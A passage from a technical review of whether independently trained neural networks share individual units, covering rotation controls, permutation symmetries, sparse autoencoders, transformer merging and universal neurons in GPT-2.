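Two layers can contain the same information without sharing any units, as the layer of 256 units and its rotated copy do. Real pairs of runs fall somewhere between this case and a simple reordering of units. The typical correlation of 0.4 that Jordan and colleagues found between aligned units could come from units that partly correspond, or from two arbitrary sets of axes in a space that both runs share.

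### Rotating one network's axes

The rotation control compares a unit-matching score with the score that arbitrary axes would get:

1. Record both networks' activations on the same inputs in tables A and B, match their units, and measure the average correlation between partners on held-out inputs.
2. Draw a random rotation matrix Q and replace A with AQ.
3. Match the units again from scratch and measure the new average correlation.
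4. Repeat with several rotations and compare the results with the original score.

Rotation leaves the layer's geometry and linear span unchanged, so any change in the matching score must come from the choice of axes. If the score falls, the original axes are privileged, meaning that the directions of single units recur across networks more than arbitrary directions do. If the score stays the same, the matching is evidence only of a shared space.

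Suppose two layers each have 256 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and every unit has an exact counterpart in the other layer. Randomly rotating one layer would lower the average correlation between matched units from 1 to a little under 0.2. If one layer were already a random rotation of the other, the average would be a little under 0.2 both before and after this rotation.

Khosla and Williams used a gradual version of this test to find that units matched better than they would after a random rotation. They applied fractional rotations Q^α = exp(α log Q), where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation), and the soft-matching score fell steadily as α increased. The score also fell when they compared a ResNet20 with a VGG16, and a network trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on CIFAR-100, so the shared axes don't depend on one architecture or dataset.

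In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) later extended the test to recordings from several brain systems, and also applied it to convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks handling the same sense.

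Rotating the axes can lower agreement consistently but only slightly. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared one language model, Pythia-160M, with twelve others on 627 sentences. They used activations from the residual stream, the running total that each block of the model reads and adds to. They found each unit's best partner in the other model using some of the sentences, then measured the pair's correlation on others. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a full rotation, and it fell for all twelve model pairs. A copy of Pythia-160M trained from another seed matched better than any other model, at 0.30, but its score fell by a similar amount.

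They also trained a rotation to maximize the score. On held-out sentences it scored far higher than the original axes, so a large part of what the models shared lay along directions that mix units. According to de Varda and colleagues, the original axes of the vision networks in Khosla and colleagues' work scored much closer to the best possible rotation.

The size of the fall also depends on how the variance is distributed. If one direction accounts for most of a layer's variance, nearly every rotated unit contains much of it, so rotated units still have well-correlated partners. Extreme inputs can create such a direction. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence because in most models its activations were orders of magnitude larger than those of other tokens and inflated the results.

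### Whether training creates the shared axes

Untrained networks might also have privileged axes, since the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately. De Varda and colleagues tested this at five model sizes, using pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed. Before training, the original axes scored 0.003 higher than rotated ones on average, which was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the difference was 0.014, so most of the effect was learned.

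Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reached a more sceptical conclusion about image classifiers. After the best one-to-one matching, the average correlation between units stayed nearly constant as they widened ResNet20s up to 32 times, even though the loss barrier fell. This is further evidence that wide networks can have low barriers without better-matched units. At all but the narrowest widths, matched units correlated less in trained networks than in untrained ones.

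This doesn't contradict the rotation results, because the baseline is different. Untrained units probably respond to a few simple properties of an image, such as brightness, which would make many of them correlate with one another even after a rotation. Training produces more varied units, which are harder to match. Measuring how much agreement falls under rotation, both before and after training, avoids this problem.

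Like Godfrey and colleagues, Brown and colleagues found that retraining the later layers can't undo a rotation applied before the nonlinear function. They rotated and froze the layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier one after another, retraining the rest each time, and this damaged the network about as much as leaving the same layers untrained. A network evidently needs suitable axes, but many sets of axes seem to be suitable. Which set a network uses depends partly on its early layers. When a new run started with the first two blocks of an existing network and kept them frozen, the two networks' units matched considerably better.

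Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tried to test whether the shared axes help performance. They trained 180 CIFAR-10 classifiers with an added objective to either raise or lower one layer's soft-matching score with the same layer of a reference network. At every layer, the networks trained to match the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. But two layers also get a low soft-matching score if they represent different information. Training for a low score may have made the networks discard useful information, in which case their lower accuracy is weak evidence that the shared axes help. Changing the axes while keeping the geometry fixed would be a more conclusive test.

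### Stitching with only reordering and rescaling

Stitching can also test for matching units if the map is not allowed to mix them. Godfrey and colleagues took a suitable restriction from their work on the symmetries of nonlinear functions. They define the intertwiner group of a function σ as the set of invertible matrices M for which some invertible matrix N satisfies

σ(Mu) = Nσ(u) for every u.

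For ReLU, only permutations combined with positive rescalings qualify. Swapping two units and doubling one of them meets the condition, but rotating them by 45 degrees doesn't. For example, ReLU turns u = (0, −1) into (0, 0), which every matrix N leaves unchanged. Rotating u first gives (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU turns into (0.71, 0), so no N can make the two results match.

García-Castellanos, Marchetti and colleagues (2024), in *Relative Representations*, note that the group for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, doesn't allow mixing units either. If one network is a reordered and rescaled copy of another, a stitching map from this group can join them without losing accuracy.

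Godfrey and colleagues tested this on 32 pairs of five-layer convolutional networks, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds to about 91.3 per cent accuracy. They fitted the maps at the ReLU layers by minimising the task loss. During fitting, each channel's weight could be split between several partners, but they rounded each map to a true permutation before testing it.

With unrestricted linear maps, the stitched networks were nearly as accurate as the originals. When the maps could only reorder and rescale channels, the networks lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at every layer but one. Maps that could mix channels but passed on only a few directions did worse, even though they had more parameters. The loss with reordering and rescaling grew with depth up to the third ReLU layer, then shrank at the last one. Reordering and rescaling worked considerably worse on ResNet20s,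 especially in later layers. It usually worked better on the wider ResNet18s, but accuracy at one late layer fell to chance, which Godfrey and colleagues couldn't explain.

Reordering and rescaling therefore seem to account for much, but not all, of the difference between the five-layer networks. However, the maps were fitted to the task loss, which can make a stitch succeed even when the two layers represent different things. Randomly rotating the sender would be a useful control. Only an unrestricted map can undo the rotation, so a restricted map's accuracy should drop if it relies on matching units.

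Godfrey and colleagues also compared activations directly, using a version of the Procrustes measure that allows only reordering and rescaling. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, two runs scored 0.62 at an early layer and 0.44 at a later one, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 when the measure allowed any rotation. For centred activations, scores of 0.62 and 0.44 mean that matched units had average correlations of about 0.71 and 0.38.

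In another experiment, they counted the units in ImageNet classifiers that responded to a recognisable concept. Rotating the axes lowered the count in a normal ResNet-50, but not in one without the ReLU at the end of each block. This supports the idea that the nonlinear function gives single units their special status, though the experiment tested interpretability rather than agreement between runs.

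### When affine agreement forces units to match

In some circumstances, two networks can't share a linear span without also sharing units. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved this in *Contravariance Theory* for networks with ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Suppose an affine map exactly converts one network's pre-nonlinearity values in a layer into the other's on every input in the task, and another affine map does the same at the next layer. Then every unit in the earlier layer whose nonlinearity the task uses has its own partner in the other network, identical apart from scale.

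For ReLU, the proof relies on the kink where a unit's input passes zero and its output changes from flat to rising. This creates a kink in the values that the next layer computes, and an affine map can't add or remove one.

For example, suppose run A's two units have inputs t and 1, where t increases from −1 to 1. Run B's units have the same inputs rotated by 45 degrees, 0.71(t − 1) and 0.71(t + 1). An affine map converts one pair into the other perfectly. After the ReLU, A's outputs are max(t, 0) and 1, so the first output has a kink at t = 0. B's outputs are 0 and 0.71(t + 1), which are both straight lines over this range. An affine map of them also gives straight lines, so it can't reproduce A's first output. If A's next layer uses that output, the runs no longer agree at that layer.

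A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero on the task's data and at least one of its outgoing weights is nonzero. A unit that is always positive acts as a linear function, so another run could mix it with other such units. The scale factor between partners can also be negative, since ReLU(u) and ReLU(−u) have their kink in the same place. A test of the theorem should therefore compare units before the ReLU and ignore the sign of the correlation.

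Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used units with which the layer can reach a given loss. If the layer has d units, at least a fraction m/d of them must have partners. For example, if a task requires 128 used units in a layer of 512, at least a quarter of the layer's units must have partners.

Real layers never agree exactly, so there is also an approximate version. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the root-mean-square errors of the affine maps at the two layers, and let ‖W‖ be the size of the weights between them in the second network. The fraction of units that match to an accuracy θ is at least

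m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d).

Here κ is a positive constant that depends on θ and on the set of networks being considered. As the errors shrink, the bound approaches m/d. But Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate κ for any real architecture, so nobody knows how small the errors must be for the bound to be useful. If κ is small, the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing.

A second theorem assumes affine agreement only at a late layer. Units in the earlier layers then match, provided that those layers are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units. The result can fail for a negligible fraction of all possible weights, though training might favour these exceptions. Ainsworth and colleagues' two networks, which check two conditions in opposite orders, compute the same function with different units, so they must violate one of these assumptions.

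Trained networks meet the assumptions only partly. Yamins and Nayebi cite a 2025 finding by Thobani and colleagues that AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds came close to linear agreement before each nonlinear function, but agreed much less after it. The theory predicts this if the networks use their nonlinearities. Yamins and Nayebi also suspect that m/d is moderate or high in practice, since larger models keep improving, and suggest estimating it by removing units or narrowing layers. However, Li and colleagues' groups of similar units suggest that trained layers are not minimal, and most units in Ito and colleagues' very wide networks were nearly idle.

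The theorem still implies that if used units in a layer of one ReLU network have no partners in another, the two networks can't agree exactly up to an affine map at both that layer and the next. So a rotation of the axes can't be the only reason the units match poorly. Some of what the units compute must also differ, though the networks may still represent the same features.

### The same features in different mixtures of units

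Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. This works if the features are sparse, meaning only a few are present in any one input. A unit might then respond to both cats and cars, and the other active units would show which is present. Two runs could learn the same features but combine them differently within their units.

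To keep the arithmetic short, suppose there are four uncorrelated features of equal variance and only two units, each of which adds up two features:

| | First unit | Second unit |
|---|---|---|
| Run A | f₁ + f₂ | f₃ + f₄ |
| Run B | f₂ + f₃ | f₄ + f₁ |

Each unit in A shares one feature with each unit in B, so every correlation is 0.5. The layers also have different linear spans. Both spans contain the sum of all four features, but the difference between A's units is uncorrelated with everything in B, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0. The theorem about affine agreement doesn't apply, even though both runs depend on the same four features.

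The rotation control can also mislead here. Rotating A by 45 degrees turns one of its units into a multiple of f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄, which has a correlation of 0.71 with both of B's units. If both of B's units can be matched to that same unit, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.71. With one-to-one matching it falls to 0.35, because the other rotated unit is uncorrelated with both of B's units. Failing to find privileged axes with a rotation control is therefore not evidence that two runs learned different features, and the result should be checked with both kinds of matching.

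A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate features. It is a small network trained on a layer's activations, a, in two steps:

c = TopK(Ea + e), followed by â = Dc + b.

The first step produces a list of values c, called latents, usually longer than the list of units. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second step reconstructs the activations from the few that remain. Training adjusts E, D, e and b to make â as close as possible to a. Each column of D is a direction that may correspond to one feature, and researchers can match latents across runs the same way they match units.

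*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* uses toy models whose true features are known. The models had to compress and reconstruct data containing 64 features, each present 10 per cent of the time. Sparse autoencoders with 64 latents each raised the agreement between seeds at two of the three model sizes. In the 32-unit models, which both represented nearly all the features, the soft-matching score between latents came close to 1, so ordinary unit matching had greatly underestimated what the two runs shared.

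Extra dimensions and sparsity can change a matching score by themselves, so the researchers also used untrained autoencoders of the same size as a control. In image classifiers trained on ImageNet from different seeds, matching latents instead of units raised agreement in the deep layers. Linear regression improved only when it predicted one network's units from the other's latents. The autoencoder's nonlinear first step can sometimes separate more features than there are units, which a linear map of the units can't do. In the four-feature example, a regression on the separated features would predict both of B's units exactly.

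With real networks, nobody knows the true features, and the autoencoder adds uncertainty because it can find different features when trained with a different seed. A low score between latents may therefore mean only that the autoencoders learned different directions. A high score on held-out inputs, well above the untrained control, is good evidence that two runs share features, but it doesn't show that their individual units correspond.

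The axes defined by single units can be privileged even when each unit mixes several features. As de Varda and colleagues point out, a unit only needs to respond to some features more strongly than a random direction would. If those preferences recur across runs, rotation lowers the matching score even though no unit represents only one feature.

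## Running the tests on transformers and language models

Most of the networks discussed so far have been perceptrons or convolutional networks, where each hidden layer has its own units and its own permutation. Transformers, the networks behind language models, have several kinds of hidden coordinates, which don't all have the same symmetries.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, the residual stream, and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has two parts, each of which takes the list as input and adds its output to it. The first is attention, in which several parallel heads copy information between tokens. The second is a feed-forward layer, a perceptron with one hidden layer that processes each token separately. Researchers usually call its hidden units the neurons of a language model. Normalisation layers before or after these parts scale the list to a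 standard size.

### Which parts can be reordered

Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, worked through the symmetries of each part:

| Part | Changes that leave the model's function the same | How many separate choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a feed-forward layer | Any reordering | One per block |
| Whole attention heads | Any reordering | One per block |
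| Coordinates inside a head | Any invertible mixing | Two per head |
| Coordinates of the residual stream | Any reordering, and any rotation or reflection | One for the whole model |

A transformer's feed-forward layer works like the perceptrons described at the start of this report. If its activation function is GELU, reordering the hidden units is the only way to change the weights without changing the layer's output. ReLU also allows units to be rescaled and split.

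A head decides how much to copy between two tokens by computing a score from their residual streams, x and y. Before scaling, the score is

(xW_Q)(yW_K)ᵀ = xW_QW_Kᵀyᵀ.

An attention head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. Replacing W_Q with W_QM and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product the same for any invertible matrix M, so the choice of coordinates inside a head is arbitrary. The same is true of the value and output matrices, which determine what the head copies. The order of the heads doesn't matter either, because their outputs are added together. But moving one coordinate from one head to another changes the function, so a valid matching has to pair whole heads.

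Every block adds to the same residual stream, so any reordering of the stream's coordinates has to be the same in every block and in the embeddings that first turn tokens into numbers. The residual stream also allows rotations, because no nonlinear function acts on its coordinates one at a time. The only nonlinear step on the stream itself is normalisation. RMSNorm, a common version, divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all the coordinates, √(mean of xᵢ²).

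For example, RMSNorm turns (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Rotating (3, 4) by 45 degrees gives (−0.71, 4.95), which has the same length, and RMSNorm turns that into (−0.20, 1.40). Rotating (0.85, 1.13) by 45 degrees gives the same result. It therefore doesn't matter whether the rotation comes before or after RMSNorm, and the next weight matrix can undo it. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which would make the order matter, but one can first move these factors into the next weight matrix. LayerNorm, an older version that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, becomes an RMSNorm after a similar rearrangement.

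### What an index in the residual stream could mean

A feed-forward neuron's index is arbitrary, but the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so another run could have the same neuron at a different index. The architecture gives no such reason to expect residual stream coordinates to match, even after reordering. If coordinate 17 tracks whether a text is in French, the weights can be changed so that this information is spread evenly over all the coordinates while the model still computes exactly the same function. Coordinate 17 would mean the same thing in two runs only if training favoured certain directions and also put them in a certain order, and the architecture requires neither.

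Plain gradient descent shouldn't favour any direction. The earlier argument about exchangeability also applies to rotations if the initial weights come from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction and the normalisation layers have no learned factors. Rotating the initial weights then rotates the trained weights the same way, and all rotations are equally probable.

This argument doesn't hold for Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's own gradients, so on the first step every weight moves by about the same amount, differing only in sign. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), the step is proportional to (1, 1). In coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (−0.71, 4.95) and the step is proportional to (−1, 1), which is (0, 1.41) in the original coordinates. Adam's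 path therefore depends on the axes, so it could make single coordinates special even though the architecture doesn't. Learned normalisation factors could do the same.

The slightly privileged axes that de Varda and colleagues found in the residual stream of Pythia models fit this explanation, since most of the effect appeared during training. But they didn't vary the optimiser, so the cause is uncertain. Adam applies the same update rule to every coordinate, so although it can make the axes meaningful, it can't determine how they are numbered.

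### Averaging aligned transformers

Verma and Elbayad (2024), in *Merging Text Transformer Models from Different Initializations*, made an early attempt to align and average independently trained transformers. They used all ten pairs of five BERT models trained from different seeds, and matched units by the correlation of their activations on about 100,000 sentences. For attention, they found the best pairing of coordinates for every possible pair of heads, one from each model, then used the scores of those pairings to match the heads.

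Alignment reduced the loss barrier, the extra loss on the line between two models' weights, but the barrier remained large. It was 4.31 with only the feed-forward neurons aligned and 3.71 with the attention heads aligned as well. A matching that ignored the boundaries between heads, and so changed the model's function, gave 3.97. After alignment, the average correlation between paired units was at most 0.3 in every layer.

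When Verma and Elbayad aligned only the residual stream, the barrier rose from 4.95 with the original order to between 7.3 and 7.6 with the three valid permutations they tried. They attributed the increase to a lack of freedom, since one permutation has to serve the whole model. This may be part of the explanation, but it's odd that the original order did better, because in independent runs it should be no better than a random one. Measuring the barrier for random permutations would show whether the original order was special or the matched ones were unusually bad.

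Theus and colleagues suspected that permutations were the wrong kind of map for the residual stream, so they allowed rotations instead. Their weight matching pairs the neurons in each feed-forward layer, pairs attention heads by comparing the matrix products that define them, and finds one rotation for the residual stream by the Procrustes method. Their learned matching starts from that solution and uses gradient descent to lower the loss of the averaged model. After each step, it replaces the adjusted matrices with the nearest permutations and rotation.

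They tested small vision transformers with six blocks, trained from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small GPT-2-style language models trained on books. The table shows the loss barriers on test data:

| Method | Residual stream | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | Original order | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | Permutation | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
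| Weight matching | Rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, permutations only | Permutation | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | Rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the residual stream can be rotated as well as permuted. On CIFAR-10, permutations alone left a barrier of 0.45, and allowing rotations removed it. On GPT-2, allowing rotations reduced the barrier from 1.58 to 0.41. The averaged model typically gives the correct next token a probability about four fifths lower than the originals do at a barrier of 1.58, and about a third lower at 0.41. The GPT-2 result also comes from only one pair of models, much smaller than current ones.

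These results are evidence against a one-to-one correspondence between residual coordinates. If the second model had the same coordinates as the first in a different order, a permutation should have been enough to align the models, unless the search failed to find it. The rotation that weight matching found was also far from the identity, so the coordinates didn't already line up by index.

For the feed-forward neurons, the evidence is more favourable but indirect. Theus and colleagues report that learned matching left the pairings of neurons and heads from weight matching essentially unchanged and mainly made small corrections to the rotation. The pairings may already have been good, or gradient descent may rarely change a permutation when it starts from a reasonable one and runs for only a few epochs. Keeping the rotation and shuffling the neurons within each layer would show how much the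 low barrier depends on the pairings.

### Neurons that recur across GPT-2 seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for individual counterparts directly. They compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, at two sizes, on 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron in the first model, they found the highest correlation with any neuron, in any layer, of each other model. They then subtracted the highest correlation with any direction in a randomly rotated copy of that model's layers:

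excess correlation = average over the other models of (best match among neurons − best match among rotated directions).

This applies the rotation control from the previous section to one neuron at a time. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledge that no threshold is principled. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) passed, compared with 1.26 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 per cent in GPT-2 small.

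The test is strict, because a neuron whose best rotated match has a correlation of 0.2 needs a real match above 0.7 to pass. A neuron that fails may still have a fairly similar partner, so the result doesn't mean that 98 per cent of neurons have no counterpart. Chance explains almost none of the matches, because with 100 million tokens the best match among 98,304 unrelated neurons would typically have a correlation well below 0.01.

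A neuron's best correlation also varied little from model to model. For universal neurons, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four correlations averaged 0.105. A neuron with a close counterpart in one run therefore usually had one in every run, which is stronger evidence of correspondence than a match between two runs. The closest counterparts also tended to be at a similar depth.

Many of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responded to a particular word or part of a word. Others responded to a token's position in the text, to the previous token, to plurals or negation, or to topics such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, at least one universal neuron responded mainly to that letter and to tokens starting with it. Several near-duplicate neurons often had the same function, which is a problem for one-to-one matching.

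Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow. They cite a 2023 finding by Bills and colleagues that larger models have fewer neurons with good explanations in plain language. But Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT-2 small and had less than a third of its share of universal neurons, so size can't fully account for the differences between models.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, examined when these neurons appear. They compared five GPT-2 small models a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through training, using 5 million tokens:

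| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 (per cent) | At 0.5 (per cent) | At 0.6 (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Most universal neurons had evidently appeared by the first checkpoint, and over 80 per cent of them were still universal at the next one. In the last two of the twelve layers, the figure was over 90 per cent. These shares aren't directly comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues, because Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each pair of models instead of to an average over four. The table also shows that nearly five times as many neurons count as universal when the threshold is lowered from 0.6 to 0.4.

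They then set the outputs of all universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions a lot, particularly when the neurons were in the first layer. Setting all the other neurons to zero reportedly changed the predictions very little. If this is right, GPT-2 small would make nearly the same predictions without about 94 per cent of its feed-forward neurons. That is hard to believe, and the experiment needs repeating.

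A better control would be to remove the same number of other neurons with similarly large weights from the same layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights, so removing them might do more damage even if they did not recur in other runs.

The share of universal neurons could be low even if every neuron in two models represented exactly one feature. A language model has far more possible features than neurons, so the two models could represent different sets of features.

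Matching positive and negative activations separately might reveal more counterparts in models whose neurons, unlike GELU neurons, can take strongly negative values. Suppose a neuron in one run is positive for dogs and negative for computer code, and a neuron in another run is positive for dogs and negative for dates. If the three features are uncorrelated and equally strong, the two neurons have a correlation of only 0.5, and neither would count as universal. But their positive activations, matched separately, would agree perfectly.

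### Reseeding a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoder features might recur across training runs even if single neurons rarely do. But the autoencoder has its own random seed, so two sets of features may differ because of the models or because of the autoencoders. Researchers can train two autoencoders on the same model, or train the model itself twice. Most published figures come from the first kind of experiment, so they measure the reliability of the autoencoder rather than agreement between models.

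Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations, in the same order, changing only the seed. The two autoencoders' directions are comparable because they lie in the same activation space. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They matched latents between the two autoencoders by solving the assignment problem twice, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both solutions matched it to the same latent, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

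By this definition, autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their latents on a layer of Pythia-160M and 30 per cent on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder misses some meaningful features.

Smaller dictionaries are much more stable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) trained autoencoders from different random seeds on the output of a Gemini embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) used only 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's reasoning into types.

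| Activations | Latents | Matched after reseeding the autoencoder (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences from a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters | 15 | 93.3 |
| Gemini text embeddings | 512 | 91.8 |
| Gemini text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0 |
| Gemini text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5 |
| Pythia-160M, one feed-forward layer | 32,768 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B, one feed-forward layer | About 131,000 | 30 |

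The rows use different models and somewhat different rules. Peng and colleagues required only the decoder directions to agree, which is a looser test than the one Paulo and Belrose used. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both a loose and a strict count, which makes such comparisons easier. But agreement also falls as dictionaries grow within single studies. Paulo and Belrose found this, and they also found that agreement fell when more latents could be active at once and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on large activations were also more stable than TopK autoencoders.

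Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder usefully divides up the activations but does not list the model's true features. Peng and colleagues argue that such a list may exist. They proved that if activations are sparse sums of fixed features, a well-trained dictionary recovers the most common ones, and a larger dictionary recovers more. The theorem gives no guarantee for rarer features, so the seed could still affect which of those are recovered.

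Their counts fit this. The matched share falls as the dictionary grows, but the number of matched latents rises from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. About 73 per cent of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096 also had a match in every larger dictionary they trained, up to 131,072. This is good evidence for a stable core of common features, but it doesn't show whether the unmatched latents are rare features that a larger dictionary would recover or arbitrary choices.

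Some unmatched latents seem to represent the same information in different ways. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while each unstable latent has little effect on its own. In a synthetic model with known features, autoencoders could recover the subspace spanned by a group of features but divide it into different latents with each seed. Networks can likewise share a span without sharing individual units.

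### Retraining the model

If researchers retrain the model itself, they can't use cosine similarity to compare the directions of the two models' autoencoders, because the directions lie in different spaces and the residual streams may differ by a rotation. They have to correlate the latents' activations on the same texts instead.

Peng and colleagues compared latents from two embedding models, Gemini's and one based on Llama, with 131,072 latents each. About 11,000 latents (8 per cent) matched at a correlation of 0.7 or more, and about 27,000 (21 per cent) at 0.5 or more. These models differ in much more than their seed, so two training runs of one model would probably match more closely.

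A low share of matched latents is also hard to interpret without knowing how well two autoencoders trained on the same model agree. If only half the latents reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a new seed, two runs with a match rate of 50 per cent could still have all their features in common. The remedy is to train two autoencoders on each run and score every pair by the correlation of their latents on the same held-out texts. If pairs from different runs agree about as well as pairs from the same run, retraining the model has added no detectable disagreement. Only lower agreement between runs than within them is evidence that the two models learned different features.

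## Testing whether a feature keeps the same index in every run

The tests so far either ignore the order of the units or search for the best-matching order. To test whether a feature keeps the same index, researchers have to compare unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on, without reordering them.

### Same-index pairs against random pairs

Let R be the table of correlations between the d units of a layer in run A and the d units of the same layer in run B. The same-index score is the average of the entries on its diagonal:

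S = Σᵢ rᵢᵢ / d.

The score S means little without a baseline, because many units may respond to a common property such as brightness and so correlate with one another. The baseline comes from shuffling the units of run B many times and computing S each time. Over all possible shuffles, S averages to the mean of all d² entries in R.

In the three-unit table that illustrated activation matching, the same-index pairs average 0.63 and all nine entries average 0.41. But three units have only six possible orders, so chance alone would produce the best order one time in six. Wide layers give much stronger evidence. The shuffled scores have a standard deviation of about s/√(d − 1), where s is the typical size of R's entries after subtracting the row and column averages. With 512 units and s = 0.1, that is 0.0044. If just 5 per cent of the units kept their index, with correlations 0.8 above the baseline,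 S would rise by 0.04, or nine standard deviations.

Zhu and colleagues turned this comparison into a formal test for language models. The p-value is the share of orders, counting the original, that score at least as high as the original. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. The test works with any similarity measure, including one that compares weights. They proved that it is valid as long as one network meets the conditions that make the index arbitrary, regardless of how the other was produced. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, requires a slightly more general proof because any particular sequence of random choices treats some units differently.

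In independent runs of a standard network, units with the same index should be no more similar than randomly paired units, since neither the initial weights nor the training favours any index. If they are more similar, the most likely explanation is that the runs shared a starting point, or that the code treats units differently, for example by using a learning rate that depends on the index.

Aligning the units first would hide such an excess, because the best pairing has the same total correlation regardless of the order of run B's units. But the permutation used to align them still shows how their indices correspond. A faster version of Zhu and colleagues' test pairs units by weight matching and checks whether the indices of paired units are correlated, as they are for related models.

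A significant result for one pair of runs shows only that those two runs share a unit order. Showing that unit 17 is the dog unit in every run requires training with many seeds and finding each time that the new run's unit 17 is the best match for the original unit 17.

### Runs that split after shared early training

Two runs may keep their hidden units in the same order if they share their early training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different data order and different random changes to the images. They measured the error at 30 points on the straight line between the two final networks, without first aligning their units. They called the network stable if the error rose by less than 2 percentage points.

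| Network and data | Earliest stable split | Share of training completed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | Before training | 0 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20 |

Except for LeNet, when networks split before training, the error between them rose to the level of random guessing, even though they had started from identical weights. When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the full training schedule after the split, the results hardly changed, so having less training left does not fully explain why later splits were more stable. The table is based on test error. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any split they tried.

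These results suggest that units keep their index after a late enough split, but they don't prove it. The error describes the whole network, so a few units could trade places without raising it by 2 points. Ito and colleagues found that very wide networks can average well even with their units in random order. A barrier doesn't prove that units have moved either, since they may have stayed in place and learned different features. Computing S for copies that split at different times would test this directly.

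Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from this experiment by giving both copies the same batches in the same order. They then made one small change to the weights of one copy. Changing a single weight was enough to create a barrier between the final networks if it was done early in training, but not if it was done later.

Early differences can also outlast a long period of identical training. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks from the same initial weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits with identical batches. Within 10,000 steps, both networks in 16 of the 20 pairs reached at least 97 per cent accuracy and differed by at most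 0.2 points. But their activations still differed, with one minus CKA averaging 0.139 over two layers, and the two networks disagreed on 3.1 per cent of the test images.

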